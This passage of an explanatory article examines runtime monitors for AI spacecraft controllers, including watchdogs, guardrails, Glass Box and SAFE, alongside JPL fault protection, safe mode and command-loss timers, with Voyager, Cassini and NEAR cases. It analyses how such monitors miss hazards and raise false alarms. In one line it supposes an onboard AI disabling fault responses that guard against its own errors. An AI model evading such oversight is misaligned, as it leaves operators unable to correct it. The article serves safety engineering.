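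The flight also tested two kinds of monitor. A watchdog estimates whether the AI is entering situations that engineers have not verified, so that the craft can switch to a backup system. A guardrail compares the craft's state and the network's commands with fixed safety limits. Both ran in shadow mode, recording what they would have done without intervening. The flight therefore showed that the network could point the satellite, but not that a monitor could take control from it.

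AFRL calls the flight a shift from AI that manages sensors to AI that directly commands a spacecraft's orientation, but an earlier network, trained entirely in simulation, had already controlled the orientation of InnoCube, a small German satellite (*LeLaR*, 2025). *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network met its pointing target of 1° per axis in all seven trials, while the satellite's usual controller met it in three of seven.

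In October, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) gave much more detail on what appears to be the AFRL flight. The paper, whose testing framework is based on AFRL's research, describes a network that had to keep a sensor within 30° of a chosen direction and at least 45° away from the Sun. The network chose a series of orientations, and the satellite's ordinary attitude control system carried them out. InnoCube's network had more direct control, since it commanded the reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a satellite.

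As the Sun moved towards the chosen direction, the network turned the sensor away. The satellite kept to the Sun limit throughout, but about 1,250 seconds into the test it drifted more than 30° from its target. This may have been unavoidable, because no orientation can meet both requirements once the Sun is within 15° of the chosen direction.

The watchdog, called BetterNet, is a statistical model that predicts the network's performance from its internal activity. Its predicted chance of success began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite missed its pointing requirement. That warning would be useful on a craft with a backup ready, but one event in one flight can't show how often the watchdog raises false alarms. A backup controller would also have had to deal with the Sun. The guardrails' results, which Hobbs and colleagues leave to a later paper, are still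 unpublished.

### What the October framework recommends

The framework addresses what Hobbs and colleagues call a "trust gap": operators don't trust autonomous systems enough to test them much in space, and the systems can't earn trust without those tests. Under the framework, systems go through increasingly realistic tests on the ground, then fly with watchdogs and guardrails.

Engineers start with thousands of simulations that take little computing power. They then run the AI on the flight processor, connected to a simulated satellite, and later add real control electronics and wheels. For AI that relies on cameras, robot arms or drones can imitate the satellite's motion. At each stage, the AI's commands must change the simulated craft's state, and the AI must respond to the result. Traditional tests often feed the software recorded data instead, which can show that it runs but not what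 effects its decisions have.

Before the flight, the team ran ten tests with the processor and eight with the added hardware. In the processor tests, they found an error in the orientation calculation and saw that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. Either fault could have wasted the limited test time in orbit. After the flight, the team compared the results with simulations that used the satellite's real starting conditions. The simulations matched the flight well, usually to within 5°. This is stronger evidence that the simulator's physics is accurate than that it can predict a flight in advance.

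In this framework, the choice of monitor depends on what the AI controls. A filter works best with access to low-level commands such as thrust or torque. When the AI only chooses orientations, as it did on this flight, a guardrail must either adjust the goals it receives or switch to another controller. Such guardrails tend to intervene earlier than necessary and cannot directly enforce every limit on torque or speed.

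### Shield AI's orbital test

In another 2026 test, safety software checked the AI's commands. donmcgee (2026), in *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy*, reports that Hivemind, an AI pilot that the defence company Shield AI had previously flown on aircraft, ran on a satellite in low Earth orbit. Over consecutive 24-hour periods, it managed imaging tasks, battery charge, pointing and satellite health checks. The satellite carried out 189 commands generated by Hivemind and validated by SAFE, a safety framework from the software company Sedaro.

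This is a better test of a monitor in use than a shadow-mode run, but the companies' announcement doesn't say how many commands SAFE rejected or list the limits it enforced. SAFE may have prevented several accidents, or it may never have needed to intervene. Even if all 189 commands were sound and typical of Hivemind's work, its error rate could still be up to about 1.6%, by the 3/n rule for random samples.

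Flight evidence is rare. Lu and colleagues reviewed 203 papers on reinforcement learning for spacecraft and found only three that reported a learned controller working in orbit. The three papers covered two flights, neither of them AFRL's. For 131 of the 203 papers, the main evidence was a simplified or unspecified simulation, or something else outside the review's stronger categories.

### Glass Box, a proposal without a flight

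*Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) proposes a monitor, Glass Box, that would check every action an onboard AI tries to take. Its six rules cover spare power, temperature, collision risk, battery charge, radiation and the AI's confidence in its own output. If an action passes all six, Glass Box approves and logs it. If the action commits a serious violation, Glass Box blocks it. For a less serious violation, it flags the action, substitutes a safe one and sends a priority message to the ground. The time a check takes grows with the number of rules, regardless of the AI model's size.

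Everything in the paper is design and analysis of a simulated satellite, as Barma and colleagues state. Its main example concerns a satellite three minutes from entering Earth's shadow. The solar panels supply 4.20 watts and the satellite's basic systems use 3.70. The AI proposes to search pictures for wildfires, which would take another 0.52 watts:

4.20 − (3.70 + 0.52) = −0.02 watts

The rule requires a surplus of at least 0.5 watts, so Glass Box flags the task and postpones it by six minutes, by which time, according to the paper, the satellite will be back in sunlight.

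That delay is a mistake because the postponed task would start in darkness, when the panels produce nothing. The satellite enters the shadow after three minutes and typically stays there for about half an hour. According to the paper, the solar supply should be more than 4.5 watts after the eclipse, but the task needs 4.72 watts to pass the rule. The rule also compares consumption only with the current solar supply, so taken literally, it would flag every task during every eclipse, even with a full battery.

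A designer could easily fix all this, and checking proposed actions against physical limits is a sound idea. The example still shows why the monitor itself needs verification. Barma and colleagues used automated tools to check that their rules were consistent with one another, but consistent rules can still postpone a task to the wrong time.

### Missing hazards, bad measurements and false alarms

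A monitor guards only against hazards that someone has specified. Lu and colleagues say the same of every safety mechanism in their review. Each covers the limits written into it, under its own assumptions, and does not make the whole mission safe. A guardrail that keeps a sensor away from the Sun will not detect that the antenna has turned away from Earth. A monitor on Deep Space 1's engine could have caught Remote Agent's deadlock, but only if an engineer had set a limit on how long the engine should run.

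Limits can also conflict. In their 2021 tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the aircraft may have to deal with the more urgent one first and break the other limit. A combined monitor can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

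Measurement errors are harder to guard against, because the monitor often relies on the same sensors as the AI. Suppose the braking craft's range sensor reads 50 m when the obstacle is 45 m away. The monitor permits 1 m/s, and the craft hits the obstacle at about 0.32 m/s despite full braking. If the sensor is right but the thrusters deliver only 0.008 m/s², it hits at about 0.45 m/s. Designers who allow for both errors would set the limit at √(2 × 0.008 × 45), or about 0.85 m/s. That makes the approach 15% slower even when everything works, and the craft could still hit the obstacle if the errors are larger than the designers estimated.

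A separate sensor helps, as do simple checks that readings are recent and plausible. Other checks rely on the AI's own answers. Glass Box would measure the AI's confidence by running the model 20 times with small random changes and checking how uncertain the combined answers are. This may well expose a model damaged by radiation, but it would miss an error that the model repeats in all 20 runs.

The F-16 system does not intervene when a subsystem it needs has failed, since a manoeuvre based on false data could fly the jet into the ground. The pilot can still fly the jet, but on an uncrewed craft the same design would leave the AI unsupervised just when the measurements had become unreliable. The monitor on such a craft should hand over to a backup that doesn't need the failed sensor, if one exists.

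False alarms matter because they can lead people to switch a monitor off. The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere and, last, prevent collisions. They put preventing collisions last because pilots would otherwise have refused to use the system. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. So the designers measured when pilots themselves would pull up, and set the system to act later than that.

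False alarms can waste far more time on a distant craft than on one with a pilot aboard. A monitor that checks once per second and wrongly intervenes once in a million checks would raise about 32 false alarms a year. If each one stopped the AI until people responded, and a response took 19 hours and 40 minutes as in the earlier Mars example, the craft would lose about 26 days a year.

The monitor is also one more component that can fail or come under attack. The 2021 tutorial advises against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the task, or where a failure would endanger neither people nor the mission. An AI that only chooses which rocks to photograph probably doesn't need runtime assurance.

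### Whether to continue or stop

After intervening, a monitor can either let the mission continue or stop the AI and wait for people. In the 2026 framework, Hobbs and colleagues favour continuing where possible, with guardrails that correct the AI or switch to another controller and avoid safe-mode responses that in effect end the mission. Test time in orbit is scarce, and the most useful data come from near a system's limits, where a cautious monitor would end the test. Stopping can also be dangerous. If a craft about to dock switched off its thrusters, it would keep drifting towards its target.

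The argument for stopping is that an intervention may reveal a wider fault. If an AI tries to fly into an obstacle, its other decisions become suspect too, including those that no rule covers. A filter can hide the fault by correcting one bad command after another while the craft achieves nothing. Glass Box takes this stricter view, and its safe mode would last until recovery was explicitly confirmed.

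Lu and colleagues describe a stop during a test of Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. A learned controller's first attempt to return to the dock triggered a safe recovery. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded. The stop caused little delay because an operator was available to start again. At Mars, the same restart could have taken most of a day.

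The right response to an intervention depends largely on whether it reflects a difficult situation or a faulty AI. In the October flight data, the satellite missed its pointing requirement because the network kept the sensor away from the Sun. Stopping the network at the watchdog's first warning would have interrupted a sensible manoeuvre. Repeated corrections in easy conditions would be much stronger evidence of a fault. It is probably best for the monitor to correct isolated errors, hand over to a simpler controller if they recur, and stop the AI when the monitor's own measurements become unreliable. Even then, stopping the AI is safer only if the craft can remain stable without it for longer than T.

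## Safe mode and the handover back to people

JPL designs its spacecraft to remain stable without help for about two weeks after a fault, a rule set out in its guide for engineers, *Fault Protection* (1995). That is about 17 times as long as the human response in the earlier Mars example, which took 19 hours and 40 minutes. The spacecraft reaches this stable state through fault protection, which protects the whole craft and is older and simpler than the monitors that watch an AI controller.

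### Monitors, thresholds and responses

Each fault-protection routine pairs a monitor with a response, which is a prepared list of actions. The monitor compares a measurement, such as a voltage or a tank pressure, with a threshold that engineers chose in advance. Often, the monitor requests the response only after a persistence filter has counted enough consecutive readings past the threshold. According to Morgan, the filter stops brief disturbances from triggering a response. It can also give equipment time to start up or let another monitor detect the fault first.

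Suppose a noisy sensor gives a false bad reading once in a thousand checks, and the monitor checks it once per second. Without a filter, the monitor would raise about 86 false alarms a day. With a filter that requires three bad readings in a row, and if the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.001³, or one in a billion, which is about one false alarm in 32 years. The filter delays the response to a real fault by only two seconds.

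But the errors may not be independent. A sensor stuck at a bad value will get past any persistence filter, so JPL wants monitors to detect and ignore failed sensors where possible. If a false alarm could do serious harm, such as cutting off the signal to Earth, two independent detections must agree before the response starts.

Some filters work much more slowly. Cassini had 192 electronic power switches that cosmic rays occasionally tripped (Morgan, 2011, *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*). Its operators added software that checked one switch per second and responded after finding the same switch tripped on three consecutive passes. Each pass took 192 seconds, so the response came 6.4 to 9.6 minutes after the trip. For one instrument, the software then turned on a replacement heater to keep the instrument from getting too cold.

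### A shorted power unit on Cassini

Cassini ran on three generators that made electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium. Morgan traces what the craft would do if one of them short-circuited. The main computer could lose power too, in which case it could not start safe mode and the mission would be over. The power subsystem therefore handles the first steps itself:

1. It detects that the voltage has stayed below the threshold for as long as the persistence filter requires.
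2. It isolates all three generators from one another with diodes and switches off all non-essential equipment.
3. It restores the voltage, then turns on the essential equipment, including the main computer.
4. It sets a flag for each generator to record that the voltage dropped.
5. Fault protection on the main computer reads the flags, checks each generator and reconnects the ones that work.
6. The main computer starts safe mode.

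Safe mode switches off the instruments and puts the remaining hardware into a safe configuration. It points the large high-gain antenna at the Sun, which keeps temperatures within limits. It communicates through a low-gain antenna, whose wide beam needs much less precise aiming, and sets the data rates to 5 bits per second to Earth and about 7.8 from Earth. At 5 bits per second, a 1,000-byte status report takes almost 27 minutes.

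Safe mode also cancels the running command sequence, because people wrote it for a craft in normal condition. The next command in the sequence might turn on an instrument that the two remaining generators can't power, or point the craft away from the Sun. Milder fault responses can leave a sequence running. Under JPL's rules, a fault response should stop an ordinary sequence only if the two would interfere with each other.

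### What people decide

JPL's rules don't allow fault protection to restart an ordinary sequence that it has stopped, so people decide when normal work can resume. This is sensible because the software may, for example, correct a drop in voltage without determining what caused it or whether the same sequence would cause it again.

To make that decision, operators need to reconstruct what happened. The craft's telemetry must show which equipment is on, which monitors are enabled and which responses have run. It must also include what each monitor detects, even when operators have disabled that monitor. Ideally, the craft also reports how close each measurement has come to its threshold, which can reveal a near miss.

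Cassini's team originally allowed two weeks for a recovery. This became too long when the craft reached Saturn in 2004, because each orbit now needed three small course corrections and a long stop could have taken it off its planned route. The team added a response that switched to the high-gain antenna one hour after safe mode began. Morgan reports that this raised the command rate to 250 bits per second and the data rate to Earth to 1,896, at which the same status report takes about four seconds. Recovery can be much quicker when the cause is simple. The rover Curiosity entered safe mode in March 2013 because a command file had failed a check. Engineers soon found the software problem and expected to resume science within days, according to JPL's *New Curiosity Safe Mode Status Expected to Be Brief*.

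Operators can also use software flags to enable or disable each monitor and response, and they can change thresholds without rewriting the flight software. JPL aims to keep all monitors and responses enabled throughout the mission, which reduces the risk of having the wrong ones off when a fault occurs. Exceptions include a monitor for a device that is switched off and a monitor that a planned activity would trip.

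Engineers can wrongly decide that a monitor isn't needed. Before Cassini's launch, they waived the requirement for protection against excess tank pressure during the engine burn that would put the craft into orbit around Saturn, because they considered excess pressure extremely improbable. A month after launch, a pressure regulator leaked at 1,700 cubic centimetres per minute, a thousand times the worst rate in tests. The team had more than six years to change the plan and sent up new fault protection before the burn, which succeeded without a fault.

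### When stopping is dangerous

Safe mode works well for a coasting craft, but a craft arriving at a planet must fire its engine on time or fly past, and one that is landing can't pause halfway down. For such critical events, JPL reverses the usual priorities and puts completing the event on time ahead of the craft's own safety. A fault response may interrupt a critical sequence, but the sequence then continues without waiting for people. Operators can also disable some monitors beforehand so that false alarms don't interfere.

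A false alarm delayed NASA's Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR) mission by 13 months. On 20 December 1998, the craft began a 15-minute burn to catch up with the asteroid Eros. Its engine normally started with a jolt, which probably accelerated the craft sideways at more than 0.15 m/s². Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues (1999), in *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998*, found that engineers had set the safety threshold at only 0.10 m/s². The software averaged four readings at a time, taken 100 times per second, so a jolt lasting 0.04 seconds could stop the engine. The software stopped the burn almost at once. The signal took more than 20 minutes to reach Earth, so nobody there could know the burn had failed until after it was due to end.

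The stop then exposed a second mistake, a missing command in the script prepared for an aborted burn, and the craft began to turn out of control. Controllers lost contact for 27 hours, during which NEAR fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kilograms of fuel. Fault protection kept the battery from running flat but may have prolonged the recovery. More than 128 simulations failed to reproduce everything that happened. A second burn on 3 January 1999 put NEAR back on course for Eros, with little or no fuel to spare.

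An engine should sometimes shut down during a critical event. In December 2010, the Japanese probe Akatsuki was 152 seconds into a planned 12-minute burn at Venus when its acceleration dropped sharply and it swung 42 degrees off its heading. Six seconds later the craft shut down the engine, according to The Planetary Society's *Akatsuki update*. Akatsuki failed to enter orbit, but the fault was real. A blocked valve had restricted the fuel supply, and the engine overheated and never worked properly again. Most of the fuel was left, and five years later Akatsuki used its small thrusters to enter orbit, which a longer burn might have made impossible.

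Designers can also prepare another way to finish the event. During Curiosity's landing, the backup computer ran a program called Second Chance, which followed the main computer's progress. Tech Briefs reports that the program was designed to take control if the main computer or its software failed.

### New Horizons, ten days before Pluto

NASA's New Horizons probe had one chance to observe Pluto up close, on 14 July 2015. Rogers and Flanigan explain in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution* how its fault protection changed for the flyby. During the long cruise, serious faults suspended the running sequence and put the craft into safe mode. During the nine-day flyby sequence, the craft was in an "Encounter State", in which fault protection kept the sequence going and saved as many observations as it could. The sequence began a week before closest approach, so if the craft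 entered safe mode just before the sequence started, the team would still have time to fix the fault and rejoin it before the most important observations.

On 4 July the mission came close to needing that margin. The team was storing the flyby sequence in the main computer's permanent memory while the same computer compressed earlier data. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reports that the two tasks together overloaded the processor. The craft switched to its backup computer and, because it was not yet in Encounter State, went into safe mode. Controllers lost its signal at about 2 p.m. Eastern time and picked it up from the backup computer within 90 minutes. NASA concluded that the cause was a timing flaw in the command sequence, not a hardware or software fault on the craft.

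The flyby sequence was due to begin at 12:24 p.m. on 7 July, about 69 hours after the signal returned. Signals took nine hours to make the round trip, so the team could complete seven exchanges at most. Alan Stern, who led the mission's science, decided to give up the remaining observations before the flyby sequence to make time for recovery. He considered pictures taken from 8 or 9 million miles away less important than preparing for the flyby. The team reloaded the sequence, checked that the craft had stored it correctly and restarted the data compression. Of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, the team lost 30, none of which were needed for the main scientific goals.

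Once the craft was in Encounter State, a similar computer failure would have caused a restart instead of safe mode. Rejoining the sequence would have taken about seven minutes, so planners scheduled the most important observations more than once, at least that far apart. They had also rehearsed parts of the flyby on the craft itself in 2012 and 2013. The flyby went ahead on schedule.

### Voyager 2 at 17 light-hours

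Voyager 2 had no flyby to prepare for when its fault protection intervened on 25 January 2020, but each exchange with Earth took almost four times as long. The probe had failed to make a planned full turn to calibrate its magnetic-field instrument. An unexplained delay in carrying out the commands left two high-power systems on together, and the probe drew more power than it had available. As JPL's *Voyager 2 Returns to Normal Operations* (2020) describes, fault protection apparently switched off the science instruments to make up the shortfall. This response was narrower than Cassini's. Morgan lists an undervoltage response for the Voyagers but no general safe mode.

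Signals took 17 hours each way, so engineers waited 34 hours to find out whether a command had worked. An antenna session for Voyager lasted only about nine hours, too short to send a command and receive the result. By 28 January, three days after the fault, there had been just enough time for two exchanges, and the team had switched off one of the two systems and turned the instruments back on. The probe was collecting data again by 5 February, and JPL announced a full return to normal on 3 March, 38 days after the fault.

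JPL attributes the first few days of the recovery mainly to distance. Distance alone can't explain all 38 days, which would have been enough time for 26 exchanges. The science teams also had to check the instruments after the shutdown, which probably took much of the remaining time.

The wait was risky because the Voyagers rely partly on heat from their instruments to stay warm. With the instruments off, a fuel line could freeze and break, leaving the probe unable to point its antenna at Earth. Switching off instruments solves a power shortage immediately but can create a slower temperature problem, which people then have to manage.

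### A healthy craft with a bad plan

Much of this design would work unchanged on a craft run by onboard AI. A voltage monitor can detect an overload whether a person or an AI turned on too much equipment. But JPL's rules generally don't require fault protection to guard against design errors, operator errors or sabotage. This keeps development simpler, though designers may add such protection where practical. A bad decision by an AI is closest to a design or operator error, so a craft could meet the rules without any protection against it.

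In practice, fault protection does catch some of these errors. Morgan lists the six occasions on which Cassini had entered safe mode by the time of her 2011 account:

| Date | What went wrong | Source of the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1998 | A backup star sensor was out of line with the main one | Unforeseen; ground tests could not model it |
| January 1999 | An attitude-control setting was too sensitive | Flight software setting |
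| May 2001 | The sequence omitted a telemetry mode for the backup computer | Operator error |
| May 2003 | The sequence omitted a pointing direction | Operator error |
| September 2007 | A cosmic ray caused a radio amplifier to switch off | Space environment |
| November 2010 | A cosmic ray corrupted a command | Space environment |

None of the six involved a worn-out part. Two were operator errors, which fault protection caught because they disrupted something it monitored. An AI that made the same mistake of leaving out a pointing direction would presumably trigger safe mode too.

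Another mistake on Cassini triggered no automatic response. In May 2001, the team heated a camera to drive off contamination, as it had done before. This time the camera started at −90 °C instead of 0 °C, and its temperature rose by 120 degrees instead of 30. Afterwards, a haze of tiny particles blurred its pictures. People discovered the problem by looking at the images and cleared it with a series of further heating cycles that lasted until July 2002. The team then banned the use of both heaters at once. People also had to spot Remote Agent's deadlock on Deep Space 1.

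An AI could photograph the wrong part of a planet for weeks without triggering safe mode, because every voltage and temperature could stay normal. To detect the mistake on board, the craft would need to monitor the results of the AI's plan, such as the number of useful pictures per day. Such a monitor is harder to design than a voltage check because cloudy weather may also lower the number.

The rules also assume that a second fault will not occur until the response to the first is complete, and fault protection treats any alarms in the meantime as symptoms of the first. This keeps responses predictable, but NEAR's two mistakes show how the assumption can fail, since the missing command mattered only because the threshold had stopped the burn. AI may make such combinations more likely. For example, a failing camera could cause a navigation model to choose a bad route, adding a model error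 to the hardware fault. JPL does aim for recovery from several faults, but only if they are independent.

Some existing rules would need tightening. JPL's design allows a stored sequence to enable or disable fault responses, which is reasonable when people write and check the sequence. If an onboard AI writes it, designers should prevent the AI from changing those settings, or it could disable the protection against its own mistakes. The ban on restarting a cancelled sequence also needs to cover planning software. If a planner like Remote Agent's replanned during safe mode, it could resume the same activity under a different plan. Safe mode should suspend the planner until people enable it again, except during a critical event that the craft has to finish.

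People would also need the AI's records to make that decision. The thousand-decision log described earlier, at 200 bytes per decision, would take 3.7 days to send at Cassini's initial safe-mode rate and about 14 minutes at the faster rate. The log would also have to survive the fault. NEAR lost its detailed data when low voltage switched off the recorder, so Hoffman and colleagues had to reconstruct events from fragments in the processors' memories.

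Before restarting an AI that made a bad decision, operators have to change the model, its inputs or its permissions, because a learned model that receives the same inputs will often make the same choice. They can restart equipment unchanged after a cosmic-ray hit, since the next one may be months away. New Horizons' team could resume with the same computer and software because it had identified the two tasks that clashed and planned no further writing to permanent memory during the flyby.

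## Timers that act when no command arrives

A spacecraft in safe mode waits for people to send it a command, which doesn't help if it can't receive one. Many spacecraft therefore have a command-loss timer, a countdown, usually of several days, that restarts each time a command arrives. If the countdown reaches zero, the fault-protection software acts as if the craft can no longer receive commands and tries to restore the link.

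The software may be wrong about why no command has arrived. Morgan lists several possible causes: a broken antenna on Earth, radio interference, failed hardware on the craft, an antenna pointing the wrong way, or a command sequence that switched off the receiver by mistake. Operators may also have sent nothing. All of these look the same from on board, so the software tries the remedies the craft can carry out by itself. The long countdown acts as the persistence filter for this response.

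### Cassini's search for a working link

Cassini's response was a series of command groups, each followed by a long wait. The first group put the craft into safe mode, which alone could fix some of the possible faults, such as a bad sequence or a wrongly pointed antenna. The group also sent fresh commands to the main radio units. The software then waited 15 hours for operators to get a command through.

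If nothing arrived, the second group began swapping radio units for their backups. Later groups continued the swaps, changed antennas and turned the craft, with waits of five to seven hours in between. Finally, the routine switched to the second main computer and started again.

The waits gave operators time to try each new configuration. With Saturn 80 light-minutes away, telemetry and a command in reply would take 2 hours and 40 minutes to travel, leaving people 2 hours and 20 minutes of a five-hour wait to respond. They could also transmit without waiting for telemetry, as long as the command reached Cassini before the next swap. Once a command arrived, the software stopped the search, reset the timer and kept the configuration that had worked.

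According to Morgan, JPL's fault responses switch themselves off after their final action, so that a false alarm can't keep them running forever. The only exception is the command-loss response, which repeats until a command arrives. This is probably because people can restart any other response after it stops, but they couldn't restart this one on a craft that can't receive commands. A false alarm is also easy to end, since any valid command stops the response.

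### Choosing the length of the countdown

Suppose a craft has a five-day timer, a 15-hour wait after the first group of commands and six-hour waits after the rest. If the commands themselves take almost no time, the sixth group starts

5 days + 15 h + 4 × 6 h = 6 days 15 h

after the last command from Earth. The table compares this with a ten-day timer.

| Group | Start with a five-day timer | Start with a ten-day timer |
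| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (safe mode) | 5 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 5 days 15 h | 10 days 15 h |
| 3 | 5 days 21 h | 10 days 21 h |
| 4 | 6 days 3 h | 11 days 3 h |
| 5 | 6 days 9 h | 11 days 9 h |
| 6 | 6 days 15 h | 11 days 15 h |

If the only suitable antenna on Earth breaks down for a week, the five-day timer runs out although the craft is healthy. By the time the antenna works again, the craft has been in safe mode for two days and has swapped several good radio units for their backups. The ten-day timer would have avoided this. But if the craft's receiver has failed and only the sixth group can fix it, the ten-day timer delays the repair by five days.

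These two risks set limits on the timer:

longest expected outage < timer < time to irreversible harm − time for a full search

If outages last up to 7 days, a fuel line would freeze 14 days after the fault, and a full search takes 3 days, the timer should be between 7 and 11 days. It then outlasts any outage and leaves enough time to finish the search before the line freezes. Sometimes no length satisfies both conditions, and operators have to change the timer before a planned outage, so it must be adjustable.

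NASA's twin STEREO probes observed the Sun from opposite sides of Earth. Each had a hardware timer that reset it after about 72 hours without a command. Each probe was going to pass behind the Sun and lose contact for months, and over three months it would restart about 30 times. In slides about the mission, NASA (2015) called the resets "unavoidable" and noted that the design had not allowed for such a long silence.

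The team first tested the arrangement by sending no commands. STEREO-A passed its test in July 2014 and later came safely through its three months behind the Sun. STEREO-B restarted as planned at the end of its test, on 1 October 2014, but contact failed immediately afterwards. NASA Watch's *Loss of Contact with STEREO Behind* (2014) quotes the mission's initial finding that a series of problems in the guidance and control system had caused the loss. So the timer worked, but the restart it triggered was dangerous for an ageing probe. NASA regained contact on 21 August 2016, almost 23 months later, and the team still had to regain control of the probe's attitude.

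A restart can also restore lost contact. CAPSTONE, a small NASA craft testing navigation near the Moon, stopped receiving commands on 26 January 2023. It stayed on course and kept sending telemetry, which showed operators that it was healthy. On 6 February its command-loss timer restarted it and restored two-way contact, according to NASA's *CAPSTONE to Test Technologies After Recovery from Communications Issue* (2023). A shorter timer could have ended the problem sooner, though the delay apparently did the craft no harm.

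The same remedy failed on ICON, a NASA satellite that studied the upper atmosphere. Its team lost contact on 25 November 2022, and its timer was set to cut and restore the power after eight days. NASA's *ICON Mission Out of Contact* (2022) reports that the team still could not pick up a signal on 5 December, after the restart. Military tracking showed that the satellite was intact, but nobody re-established contact and NASA ended the mission. A timer can only trigger the actions that engineers programmed, and a restart won't repair a broken part.

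### Voyager's plan for permanent silence

Cassini's software would have searched for a command indefinitely, but the Voyager probes stop after four searches and continue their mission without human commands. The Voyager project described this arrangement in 1997 in *Voyager Approach to Maintaining Science Data Acquisition*.

The Voyager probes' timers originally ran for four weeks, but the team lengthened them to six, on Voyager 1 in October 1995 and on Voyager 2 in January 1996. Matsumoto (2016), in *Voyager Interstellar Mission*, reports that the team was still using six weeks two decades later and tried to send a command every week to reset the timer. The team could not always get antenna time, and it usually had no antenna booked to confirm that the command had arrived. With a six-week timer, it could miss five weekly commands in a row before the timer ran out.

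If the timer runs out, the software tries different combinations of receiving equipment. The timer then runs again in full before the next search. With the 1997 settings, the timetable after the last command was roughly this:

| Time since the last command | What the probe does |
| --- | --- |
| 6 weeks | Starts its first search |
| 8 weeks | Begins the first stage of the Backup Mission Load |
| 13 and 20 weeks | Starts its second and third searches |
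| 26½ weeks | Starts its fourth and last search |
| 29½ weeks | Begins the second stage of the Backup Mission Load |

Because the timer runs four times, lengthening it by two weeks delayed the final stage by eight.

The Backup Mission Load is a stored set of instructions for a probe that may never receive another command. Its first stage cancels the turns that calibrate the magnetometer and the antenna's pointing, because the probe might need corrections from Earth after those turns. It also sets the normal data rate to 160 bits per second. If a sequence from Earth is still running, the first stage waits until a day after it ends so the two can't interfere. The second stage switches off the platform that carries the cameras and prepares the remaining instruments for long-term work.

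The probe would then repeat a yearly programme of measurements and send the results to Earth. It aims its antenna using a stored table of directions. The original tables ran to 2017 for Voyager 2 and 2020 for Voyager 1, and in 2009 the team extended both to 2030. In 2016 engineers were planning to add a dated list for switching off heaters and instruments as power declined, because nobody would be able to make those choices later.

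Engineers first gave Voyager 2 a Backup Mission Load after one of its two receivers failed in 1978. The other receiver was also damaged and has since picked up only a very narrow band of frequencies, which shifts with temperature. Voyager 1 also has a Backup Mission Load. According to Matsumoto, neither probe had activated its load by 2016, so the loads were untested in flight.

Giving up the search makes sense for the Voyagers because they can do useful science without new commands. They repeat the same measurements, and a probe with a broken receiver may still have a working transmitter. Cassini's tour of Saturn needed several course corrections per orbit, so the spacecraft would soon have lost most of its value if it could not receive commands.

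The Voyager team has made similar changes to other responses. One routine used to stop most activity after certain computer errors and wait for people to respond. Engineers wrote a patch in 1995 to restart some critical functions automatically, because distance, limited antenna time and a smaller team had made waiting impractical. The patch first ran in 2014, after an error on Voyager 1, and it worked.

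### A mistaken command to Voyager 2

On 21 July 2023, operators accidentally commanded Voyager 2 to turn its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth, which stopped it from receiving ordinary commands or returning data. JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) describes two ways to recover. The probe would realign itself automatically on 15 October, as it did several times a year. Operators could also try to reach it sooner with a much stronger signal, though they warned that this might fail.

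By 1 August the Deep Space Network had combined several antennas to detect Voyager 2's carrier wave. The signal was too faint to carry readable data, but it showed that the probe was still working. The network's station in Canberra, Australia, then sent a high-power command to turn the probe's antenna back. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, so operators waited 37 hours to learn the result. Data returned on 4 August, after a two-week interruption. Waiting for the automatic realignment would have taken 86 days.

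The command-loss timer played no reported part in the recovery. If it was still set to six weeks, it would have run out at the beginning of September, and swapping receivers would probably not have corrected the antenna's direction. The automatic realignment had an advantage over the timer because it followed a calendar and would have happened whether or not the software had noticed a problem. It would also have addressed the antenna's direction, which was the fault.

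### The 2025 command pause

In 2025, NASA deliberately paused commands to the Voyagers to upgrade the 70-metre antenna in Canberra, the only one powerful enough to send them. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025) reported that the antenna would be offline from 4 May 2025 to February 2026, except for brief periods in August and December.

The first gap alone would last at least 89 days, more than twice the six-week timer. Without a longer setting, the maintenance in Australia would have caused the timers to run out in mid-June and both probes to start swapping receiving equipment. The announcement does not mention the timers, but the team can reprogramme them, and the project's manager, Suzanne Dodd, said the team had been through similar downtime before.

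The team also had to bring forward work that it could not do during the pause. Voyager 1's roll thrusters, which keep it oriented towards a guide star, were clogging and could have failed as early as that autumn. An earlier set had been out of use since 2004, when two small heaters lost power. Engineers suspected that a switch in the heaters' power circuit had flipped, and they planned to turn on the old thrusters and then restart the heaters. If the probe drifted too far during the attempt and the old thrusters fired while still cold, they could cause a small explosion.

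On 20 March the team saw the heaters warm up. The signal had taken more than 23 hours to arrive, so any damage would already have been almost a day old. The engineers accepted this risk while they could still send commands, so that the spacecraft would have a spare set of thrusters during the period when they could not reach it. JPL's *NASA Shuts Off Instrument on Voyager 1 to Keep Spacecraft Operating* (2026) reports that by 17 April 2026, after the planned end of the upgrades, they were commanding Voyager 1 again and had it switch off an instrument to save power.

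A command-loss timer responds to a loss of commands reaching the spacecraft, not to a loss of data coming back. During Voyager 1's data outage of November 2026, the timer would not have acted as long as commands were still arriving. *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) reports that Dodd compared the fault to one in 2023 that engineers traced to an onboard computer. That repair took until June 2024. NASA said on 27 November that it was still diagnosing the new fault (Tangermann, 2026, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*).

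### What silence means for an onboard AI

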